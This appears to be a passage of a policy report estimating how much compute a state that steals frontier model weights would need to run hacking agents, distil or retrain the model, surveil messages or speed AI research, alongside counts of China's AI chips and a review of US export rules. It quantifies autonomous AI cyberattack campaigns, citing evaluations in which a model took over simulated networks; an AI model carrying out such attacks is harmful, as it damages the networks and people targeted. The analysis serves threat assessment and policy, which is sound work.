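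Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, showed what a model could do with these budgets. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version later completed all of AISI's attack simulations.

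The simulated networks in the April tests were easier to attack than well-defended real ones. They had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

Bowley's *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* cites AISI's technical paper on the cost of such an attack. The best attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, cost about $80, took about ten hours and completed 22 of the 32 steps. Mythos costs five times as much per token, so a similar attempt would cost about $400. At three successes in ten attempts, that is about $1,300 per network.

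A thief uses chip time instead. If one agent occupies one B300 and an attempt takes ten hours, a server with eight B300s can make 19 attempts a day. A fleet of 1,000 H100-equivalents at the low end of the estimates, with 400 agents, can make almost 1,000 attempts a day.

Chips matter more when an attacker wants to search all widely used software for flaws. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who argues that if Mythos keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays for tokens, defenders have to use more tokens finding them than attackers use exploiting them. If he is right, a chip shortage would help defenders by leaving the thief with less compute than they have. But an attacker can put all its compute into a few targets while the defender must cover everything, so a state with a few hundred chips could still do a great deal of damage.

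Suppose a thief sets 1,000 agents to look for flaws for 20 hours. That is 20,000 agent-hours, as many hours as ten people work in a year. Running that many agents on the illustrative model would take about 80 to 2,500 H100-equivalents. A thief with a few thousand chips could run a search of this size every day.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

A thief with few chips can use distillation to spread a stolen model's capabilities. Generating 100 billion tokens of worked examples with the stolen model takes between 2,900 and 39,000 H100-equivalent days. Training a smaller "student" model with 30 billion weights on those examples adds only about 500 H100-equivalent days.

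Chinese companies already distill American models without having the weights, according to Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership*, which names large-scale distillation as one reason their models come close to American ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such models. Having the weights would still help a thief, because the developer couldn't close the thief's accounts, and the thief could record the probability that the model gives to every possible next token, which teaches a student model more than the chosen token alone.

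A student model would also be much easier to run. Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach one particular score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He warns that developers may tune their models to such tests, so a small model with the same score may be less useful in practice. Still, a thief could turn a model that needs a room full of servers into one that runs on a single uncontrolled chip, though it would lose some ability.

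In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training changes the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the compute. A million tasks with 50 attempts each, at 100,000 tokens per attempt, produce 5 trillion tokens. Generating them within three months takes 1,600 to 21,000 H100-equivalents, and training on them takes about 1,000 more.

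For large-scale reinforcement learning, a thief also needs tasks and scoring programs. The weights don't include these, but the stolen model could help write new ones. A strict chip control could probably slow this training seriously, particularly if a government wanted its chips for other things at the same time. It probably couldn't do the same to uses that need less computing power.

### Surveillance and a national economy

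Mass surveillance of text needs a lot of compute only if the stolen model reads every message. If a billion people each send 1,500 tokens of messages a day, reading them all with the stolen model would take about 9,000 H100-equivalents. A government could instead use about 300 to screen the messages with a model that has 3 billion active weights, and pass only the suspicious ones to the stolen model. Puri counts mass surveillance among the threats that limits on compute would reduce. That is more plausible for video than for text, because video takes far more computation.

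Serving a whole economy takes many more chips. If 100 million people each ask for ten answers a day, the model generates a trillion tokens daily, which takes 30,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents even if demand is spread evenly through the day. Running 10 million agents at once, one for every ten of those people, would take between 770,000 and 25 million H100-equivalents.

A chip shortage would hurt China's declared plans most by limiting how widely it can deploy AI. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to wide use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that because developers use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, a country with less compute can still build competitive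 ones, but it can't deploy them as widely or try as many approaches.

Theft has a limited effect here because China already has free models of its own to serve its economy, and it would need chips to run those too. A stolen model would give better answers, but if it were larger than the domestic models, the same chips would produce fewer answers.

### What AI research needs besides agents

Running many copies of a good research model is only part of automating AI research. Someone has to test the copies' ideas, and most tests involve training or running other models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers and compute are each of little use alone: ideas need testing, and there is no point in running chips without good ideas to test. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

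software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes both people and agents. Ten times as much labour with the same compute gives only 3.5 times as much progress. A thief with as much labour as the leader but a tenth of its compute for experiments would progress at 35% of the leader's pace, and would need almost seven times the leader's labour to match that pace. Tadepalli says that his main conclusion doesn't depend on this exact formula. The formula may overstate a thief's progress, because under it extra labour can make up for missing compute without limit.

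*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, models a thousandfold increase in research talent, with every AI researcher as good as the best humans, and finds that progress speeds up by a factor of only 25. This is a tighter limit than Greenblatt's formula, which gives a factor of about 45 for a thousandfold increase in labour. The group also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, which suggests that the company finds compute more important.

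Leading developers use a great many chips for this work. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and about half went to research and development. A developer can also start using many copies of a new model on the day training ends, because the chips that trained it can then run it. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can run "millions" of copies. A thief with 1,000 H100-equivalents could run about 13,000 copies at best, and would then have no chips left for experiments.

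Stolen weights also don't include the training code, the data, the methods for preparing it, or the records of failed experiments that a research programme uses. A strong research model could rebuild some of this, especially the code, but it would still need test runs to check whether the rebuilt methods worked, and those runs would require more chips.

Training a successor from scratch also takes many chips. A run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, as in the fine-tuning example, would take 10,000 H100-equivalents about 52 days. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations, about 220 times as large, would take about 770,000 of them 150 days. The work leading up to a final run can also cost far more than the run itself, as OpenAI's spending in 2024 showed. A thief can avoid some of this by continuing to train the stolen weights, but then remains tied to the design of a model that its developer may soon replace.

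### How much a research model is worth today

The AI evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

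Tadepalli thinks AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute deserves part of the credit. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments is a separate quantity.

The split between AI help and extra compute matters a great deal to a thief, because stealing the weights provides only the AI help. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's estimate into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. If AI's share is below half, the same arithmetic gives less than 1.4 times. Either figure is probably too high for a thief who lacks Anthropic's tools and its staff's experience with the model. At present, then, a stolen research model would be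 a useful aid to a large existing programme but would do little for a country without one.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month scenario of AI development, is the most detailed public account of a thief with too little compute. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-2, a model that triples the company's rate of algorithmic progress. In February 2027, China steals the model's weights and gives them to DeepCent, the company at the centre of its national AI effort.

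DeepCent has a lot of compute. A footnote by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues gives its main site the equivalent of 2 million H100s, and OpenBrain has about twice DeepCent's compute. China's chips are lower quality on average and come from different makers, which makes them hard to connect and program. In their scenario, the stolen model can help solve this problem, and within a month or so DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs.

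By August 2027, DeepCent has put Agent-2 to work and trained it further. DeepCent is still two months behind OpenBrain and progresses at only half its pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". Greenblatt's formula also gives half the pace if AI does all the labour and both sides run equally good models, because a developer with half the chips can run only half as many agents and experiments.

The scenario also shows why extra agents wouldn't help much. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its next model, Agent-3, and 25% for experiments. DeepCent could run a similar number of agents by giving them twice the share of its compute, but it would have a harder time matching OpenBrain's experiments.

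China steals only one model in the story. After that theft, OpenBrain closes many of its fast outside connections, so stealing Agent-3, which takes up about 10 TB, in a similar way would take more than three months. Russia fails to steal Agent-2. Its spies regularly obtain algorithmic secrets, but these are of little use without a major AI project.

The scenario's writers chose how much compute the thief had, and the thief's slower pace follows almost directly from that choice, so the scenario isn't evidence that a real theft would go this way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Those predictions concerned AI progress in 2025, so they couldn't test the scenario's account of the theft.

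Lifland and colleagues have since become much more worried about timing. In November 2026 they wrote that METR's estimate put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They think that if a company trains such a model soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and might steal the weights as well. Stealing both would be worse than the theft in the scenario, because the recipe supplies much of what the weights leave out.

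### Can a stolen research model close the gap?

Banerjee thinks theft could make it "dramatically easier" for a lagging country to leapfrog the leader. His example is an unreleased model that makes its developer's research five times faster. A thief who runs it internally gets the same speedup without having done the years of work behind it. He adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's secrets too.

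Following is also easier than leading. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says that algorithmic secrets leak as researchers change jobs, companies publish papers, and rivals learn from talking to one another's models. A thief can therefore skip many experiments that the leader had to run. A national programme can also pool chips that competing companies would otherwise divide among themselves, as China does in *AI 2027*. In that story, DeepCent goes from about six months behind in mid-2026 to two months behind after the theft.

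The case against leapfrogging is that the leader still has the model. Theft gives both sides the same quality of AI researcher, but the side with more chips can run more of them and test more of their ideas. For the fivefold multiplier, Banerjee assumes that the thief can run enough copies and has the compute to use their work. If the thief has a tenth of the leader's compute and AI does nearly all the labour, then by Greenblatt's formula it would progress at a tenth of the leader's pace. It would move faster than before the theft but still fall further behind. The leader would also be training the next model, which the thief would have to steal or build.

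A stolen research model could bring a well-equipped laggard close to the leader, but it probably couldn't take the laggard past a leader that had several times as many chips and kept advancing. The leader may stop or slow down, however. Lifland and colleagues want the leading developers to do so because they don't think the companies can yet make such powerful models safe. If OpenBrain stopped in August 2027, DeepCent, two months behind and moving at half OpenBrain's previous speed, would catch up in four months, while at a tenth of that speed it would take twenty months.

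## How much compute does China already have, and how much can it make?

The most recent estimate, published by IFP in October 2026, is that China has access to AI compute equal to 4.6 million H100s, including about 1 million that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The estimate is reported in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews. A thief who needed 1,000 H100-equivalents to run a hacking campaign or fine-tune a stolen model would use about 0.02% of that total.

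### Counting the chips

In spring 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count every AI chip that Chinese organisations had bought, smuggled, made or rented. Its article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Simulation based on reported cases |
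| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Simulation based on known projects |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The figures for legal imports are the most reliable. The sellers are public companies, and from late 2022 Nvidia made separate models for the Chinese market, so Chinese purchases are easy to identify. Chinese buyers bought about 240,000 A800s and H800s before the US government restricted those too, and then 1.5 million H20s up to April 2025. Company reports also give a fair idea of how many chips China has made. Huawei's 1.25 million chips provide over three-quarters of the domestically produced compute, and most of the rest comes from Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu.

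Rented capacity is the hardest to estimate. ChinaTalk listed the projects it knew of, estimated a capacity range for each, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The largest on its list was a ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk also asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

The day after this count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on what China uses AI for. It estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and similar work keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. If the chips that serve users are busy 55% of the time, China needs 431,000 of them, plus 128,000 for training. The article then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any given moment, divided the total of 559,000 by that share,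 and also got 2.8 million.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 431,000 already includes idle chips and dividing it by 20% counts some of the idleness twice. Dividing only the chips in use (237,000, plus about 34,000 for training averaged over the year) by 20% gives 1.4 million. The 20% figure is also largely a guess.

Official Chinese figures are also lower than ChinaTalk's total. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision in June 2025, the rated speed of about 800,000 H100s. This figure presumably excludes most smuggled chips and all compute rented abroad.

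IFP's higher figure for October is still plausible, because China has kept adding chips. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at about 880,000 H100-equivalents, which alone would raise ChinaTalk's total to 3.7 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI also estimates a higher amount of smuggled compute, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Other Chinese manufacturers and this year's imports could account for much of the remaining difference.

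These totals count China's 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Based on IFP's estimate of how fast H20s generate tokens, they are equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s for running a model. Counting them that way would add about 1.6 million H100-equivalents to either total.

### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It based this estimate on the supply of memory, which limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Together, the 1.5 million chips would supply less than 4% as much compute as the chips Nvidia will ship this year.

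| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory instead of HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

IFP's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, which David Feith cites on the Hudson Institute's website, is much lower. It works out to between 155,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, which gives some support to Epoch AI's chip count.

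Huawei's difficulties start with chip manufacturing. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

Large chips are also hard to make. If defects land at random, the share of working dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) is

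yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

so it falls quickly as dies get bigger. Epoch AI's example is a process on which 70% of dies the size of a phone chip, 137 mm², come out working. Only 12% of 800 mm² dies would. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and Huawei got many of them from TSMC through a front company. Lennart Heim, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), puts that haul at about 3 million dies, worth roughly 1 million H100s in computing power. For the 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei went down to two dies of about 400 mm². On the process in the example, about 35% of those would work, compared with 18% of the larger ones.

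The Ascend 950's smaller dies make it slower than the 910C. It has about half the calculating speed of an H100, while the 910C has about three-quarters.

SMIC could nonetheless make many more dies than Huawei can use now. SemiAnalysis conservatively forecast SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and its baseline scenario for Huawei's Ascend chips requires at most 20,000.

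High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarcer. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in late 2024, just before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. Huawei will then depend on smugglers and on Chinese memory makers, chiefly CXMT, which is only beginning to make HBM in quantity. CXMT had capacity for about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and might have capacity for 100,000 by the end of 2028. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or around 1% of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory speed, the same chips would equal 2.8 million H100s. Output could dip before then, unless Huawei keeps selling chips with slower memory.

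Huawei trails Nvidia most in computing speed. At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's next year. The B300 has only twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. If it also costs twice as much, as Epoch AI assumes, a state that only wants to generate tokens would get the same memory bandwidth per dollar from either chip.

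The 950DTs shipping this year probably have 96 GB of memory each, although Huawei also lists a 144 GB version. One copy of the illustrative model would need 24 of the 96 GB chips, compared with 16 of the 144 GB chips.

Huawei makes up for weak chips partly by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 910C chips with fast connections. The system has about 49 TB of memory, over 30 times what the illustrative model's weights take up at 4 bits, but it calculates only about as fast as 290 H100s. Running a mixture-of-experts model across so many chips is one of the jobs best suited to Huawei's hardware, because the messages between the chips are small.

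### What Chinese chips do in practice

Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by more than their rated speeds suggest. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, compared with 76% on paper. Huawei's programming tools are also much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site, but it never completed a run and went back to Nvidia.

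More recent results are better. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* reports that a group including Huawei further trained all the weights of DeepSeek V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 910Cs, or roughly 760 H100-equivalents. A thief would want to do something similar with stolen weights. The illustrative model is about twice the size of V4-Pro, and fine-tuning it by the ordinary method would need 48 TB of memory; 1,000 910Cs have 128 TB. The food delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats whether this is technically plausible as an open question.

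Chinese chips are already used commercially to run AI models. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek designed that model and could adapt it to the chips, whereas a thief has to work with whatever the American developer built. But DeepSeek also published its inference code, which gives a thief a starting point for running a stolen model on Ascend chips.

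Imports could still add compute faster than Chinese factories can. McGuire calculated that selling China 3 million H200s in one year would provide more compute than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 computes about as fast as the H100, so such a sale would increase IFP's total by about two-thirds.

### The view from above Horinger

The estimates for Huawei can be compared with evidence from one of its sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied commercial satellite images of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of a building's cooling units show roughly how much power its computers can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, 286 megawatts in total. Cottier and Bye left out a group of nearly identical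 buildings in the north of the campus because it had far fewer cooling towers.

Cottier and Bye then looked for signs of activity. Moving fans leave coloured ghosting in the images, and one picture appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running. They assumed that Huawei had filled each one with the chips it was selling four months earlier. That gives about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000.

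Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much compute as Huawei's Horinger data centre, but Horinger is growing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 81,000 in August 2026, and projects 141,000 for early 2028.

After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that are probably as large as Horinger or slightly larger. Three sites of Horinger's size would hold about 7% of the 3.6 million H100-equivalents that IFP's figures imply are inside China, or 13% of the 1.8 million in ChinaTalk's older count. If these totals are roughly right, most of China's compute is at smaller sites.

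### Does the national total matter for one stolen model?

The strongest objection to relying on chip controls after a theft is that a government could run the stolen model by reassigning chips its country already has. A version of this objection predates the worry about stolen weights. Barath Harithas's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, forecast that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. Harithas argued that the important question is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans, not how many chips each country has. He judged that China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and might keep pace as they grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

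The Horinger campus has about 113,000 chips, but the largest American site is now far ahead of it. This suggests that Harithas was right about the number of chips but too optimistic about what they would add up to. He expected this approach to fail once training a single model takes millions of chips.

ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* gives a technical reason why amassing weaker chips works badly for training. It compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. One has 1.55 million chips, many of them new and closely linked, and the other has about 7 million, mostly old or slow. Chips training a model together must keep exchanging results, and links between chips are much slower than a chip's own memory. The second country's chips therefore spend more of their time waiting, and a large training run may fail altogether.

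But Harithas and ChinaTalk were both writing about who can build the best model. Running a stolen one is much easier, because each copy needs only 16 to 56 chips and the copies don't have to communicate with each other, so a thousand copies could run in a hundred buildings. ChinaTalk reported that Chinese companies and local governments had bought chips in a rush and left many of them in scattered, poorly run data centres with few customers. Those chips are nearly useless for training a frontier model, but some could run agents well enough if each site had a few fast servers.

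Heim's case for export controls rests on how widely each country can deploy AI. He estimates that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China in 2025, and could therefore put about ten times as many AI workers into its economy. But he accepts that China can find the compute for any single project, so he and Harithas hardly disagree about the facts. Controls limit how widely China can use AI, but China can still carry out almost any single project it makes a priority.

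How much compute a stolen model would take from other uses depends on the size of the fleet running it. The table compares three fleets with IFP's total and with the lowest count, ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. The power figures assume that each H100-equivalent uses as much power as at Horinger, and the numbers of agents extend the earlier estimates for the illustrative model.

| H100-equivalents | Share of 4.6 million | Share of 1.8 million | Huawei's 2026 output | Power | Agents at once |
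|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.06% | 10 hours | 2 MW | 400 to 13,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 4 days | 21 MW | 4,000 to 130,000 |
| 100,000 | 2.2% | 5.5% | 6 weeks | 210 MW | 40,000 to 1.3 million |

Using 1,000 chips to run the stolen model would displace almost none of China's other computing. ChinaTalk estimated that about 300 million casual users, who send a few short questions a day, keep about 1,000 H100-equivalents busy. Allowing for idle time, serving those users takes about 1,800 H100-equivalents, so the stolen model would need little more than half of what China uses for translations and quick queries. Even if export controls had kept nine-tenths of the chips out of China, 1,000 would still be less than 1% of the remainder.

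A fleet of 10,000 chips equals about 8% of ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips China keeps for training, which are its best and the hardest to replace. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI companies, so a laboratory that gave up this many chips would probably have to delay a model or drop some experiments. The loss would still be small nationally, and a government could avoid most of it by using about 8,000 H20s instead.

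At 100,000 chips, the government would face a real trade-off. The stolen model would take nearly four-fifths of the training chips, or about as many chips as Chinese businesses need for all the AI they buy through domestic cloud services. Housing them all in one place would require a site larger than Horinger. A government at war or in a race for better AI might well accept that. The theft would also free some chips, since there would be less reason to finish training a domestic model that is worse than the stolen one.

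China's total compute starts to limit the thief above that level. A research programme the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, about 850,000 H100-equivalents, would need almost a quarter of the compute that remains inside China by IFP's figures, and far more than any known Chinese site holds. Horinger alone would need almost four years to train a large successor using 4 × 10²⁷ operations, even if its Ascend chips worked as efficiently as Nvidia's.

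The million H100-equivalents rented abroad could help a thief even if they never ran the stolen model. Loading stolen weights onto servers in a foreign data centre would be risky, because the data centre's owner might notice or cut off access. But Chinese companies could move ordinary work abroad, as far as China's own rules on exporting user data allow, and leave more of the chips at home for the stolen model.

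### Could China hide it?

The smaller fleets would be practically invisible in satellite images. At Horinger's ratio of power to compute, 1,000 H100-equivalents use about 2 megawatts, little more than 1% of what the campus draws. Cottier and Bye could estimate how much heat the buildings give off, but satellite images don't show which model the chips are running, so the roof of a working data centre would look the same after a switch from a domestic model to a stolen one.

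A new site for 100,000 would be harder to hide. Epoch AI has tracked each building at Horinger since the land was cleared in October 2023. Harithas suggests that China could put large clusters in aluminium smelters or in industrial parks near big dams, where their electricity use would look normal. That might hide them from someone monitoring power consumption, but it would work less well against someone counting cooling units, although heavy industry has cooling towers too. Harithas expects that the United States might learn of major Chinese advances only one to two years after they happen.

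Even a large, visible computing site is weak evidence of theft, because China has good reasons to build such sites anyway. American intelligence agencies would probably have to learn of the stolen model from human sources, intercepted messages, or the actions of the model's agents.

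## What do the export rules now cover, and what do they leave open?

American export rules restrict which AI chips Chinese companies can import or buy for use in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, they have also restricted which chips these companies can rent in large numbers abroad. A Chinese company may still rent a few hundred chips without a licence, which is enough to run many copies of a stolen model. The rules no longer list model weights as a controlled item.

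### From the first chip rule to the H200

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and went on selling, which is where the A800 and H800 came from. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed test. The main measure since then has been total processing performance (TPP):

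TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence, as do some slower ones that pack a lot of computing power into a small area. Nvidia designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, to stay outside these rules, so the government had to impose a separate licence requirement in April 2025 to stop its sale.

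A licence is also required for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China, Russia and North Korea. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement applies everywhere outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore couldn't buy H100s without a licence, but until last month it could rent them from a Malaysian owner.

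In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers and required licences for chips worldwide. It also created an export control classification number (ECCN), 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the weights were published. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that nobody could export the controlled weights to the lowest tier, which included China. Elsewhere, only companies from the most trusted countries could store them, in data centres that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff.

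A thief would have ignored the export ban, but the storage standards could have made weights harder to steal. The standards would not have covered some valuable models, such as the illustrative model in this report, which was trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a fifth of the limit. The Diffusion Rule also listed a warning sign for cloud companies, which was a customer from a restricted country wanting to rent compute to train a 4E091-class model, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. Because that warning concerned training, it would not have applied to someone who only wanted to run a model that an American company had already trained.

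The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. The following January it loosened the controls on China itself. Until then, BIS had presumed it would refuse applications to sell advanced AI chips there. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, don't. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the maker sells in the United States, and the buyer must check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A tariff on chips with the same performance accompanied the change, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

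Allowing H200 sales to China seems inconsistent with trying to limit what a thief can do with stolen weights. Sixteen H200s can run the illustrative model, and if a Chinese company keeps them in its own building, there is no foreign data center owner who might check how they are used. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that allowing the sales creates ambiguity and enforcement problems and gives China high-end chips it wouldn't otherwise have.

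### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out in May that Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips, even in data centres inside the United States. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought access to restricted technology through cloud services in third countries. The biggest cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers had reserved much of the new capacity for five to seven years.

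BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this route by restricting the hardware, without declaring that renting is an export. Anyone who exports a covered chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that the data centre receiving it will supply a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company from Macau or a D:5 country. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking who the customers are.

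*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12,000,000 TPP. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources, balance work among themselves and replicate data as a unified whole.

The rule covers chips already abroad if their use changes. For example, a data centre in Johor might buy chips for Malaysian customers and later start renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Its owner or operator would then need a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. American chips also stay under the rule when they are built into foreign-made servers.

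Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". The threat of losing future shipments of chips is weaker than an order to switch off the chips they have. Most operators will want Nvidia's next generation, so they will probably comply, but one that planned to buy nothing more from America would have less to lose. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so some operators may challenge them.

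BIS reviews applications case by case and may approve large rentals, so the rule's strictness will depend on decisions that BIS has hardly begun to make.

The rule makes several other changes:

- Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a high risk that they will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.
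- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products to show a user, are exempt from the remote-access licence.
- Chip factories and packaging firms must normally presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. The rule gives designers in countries that need licences fewer ways to show otherwise. This matters for China's own supply, given how many dies Huawei got from TSMC through a front company.
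- The Diffusion Rule formally ends, and with it the classification of model weights under 4E091.

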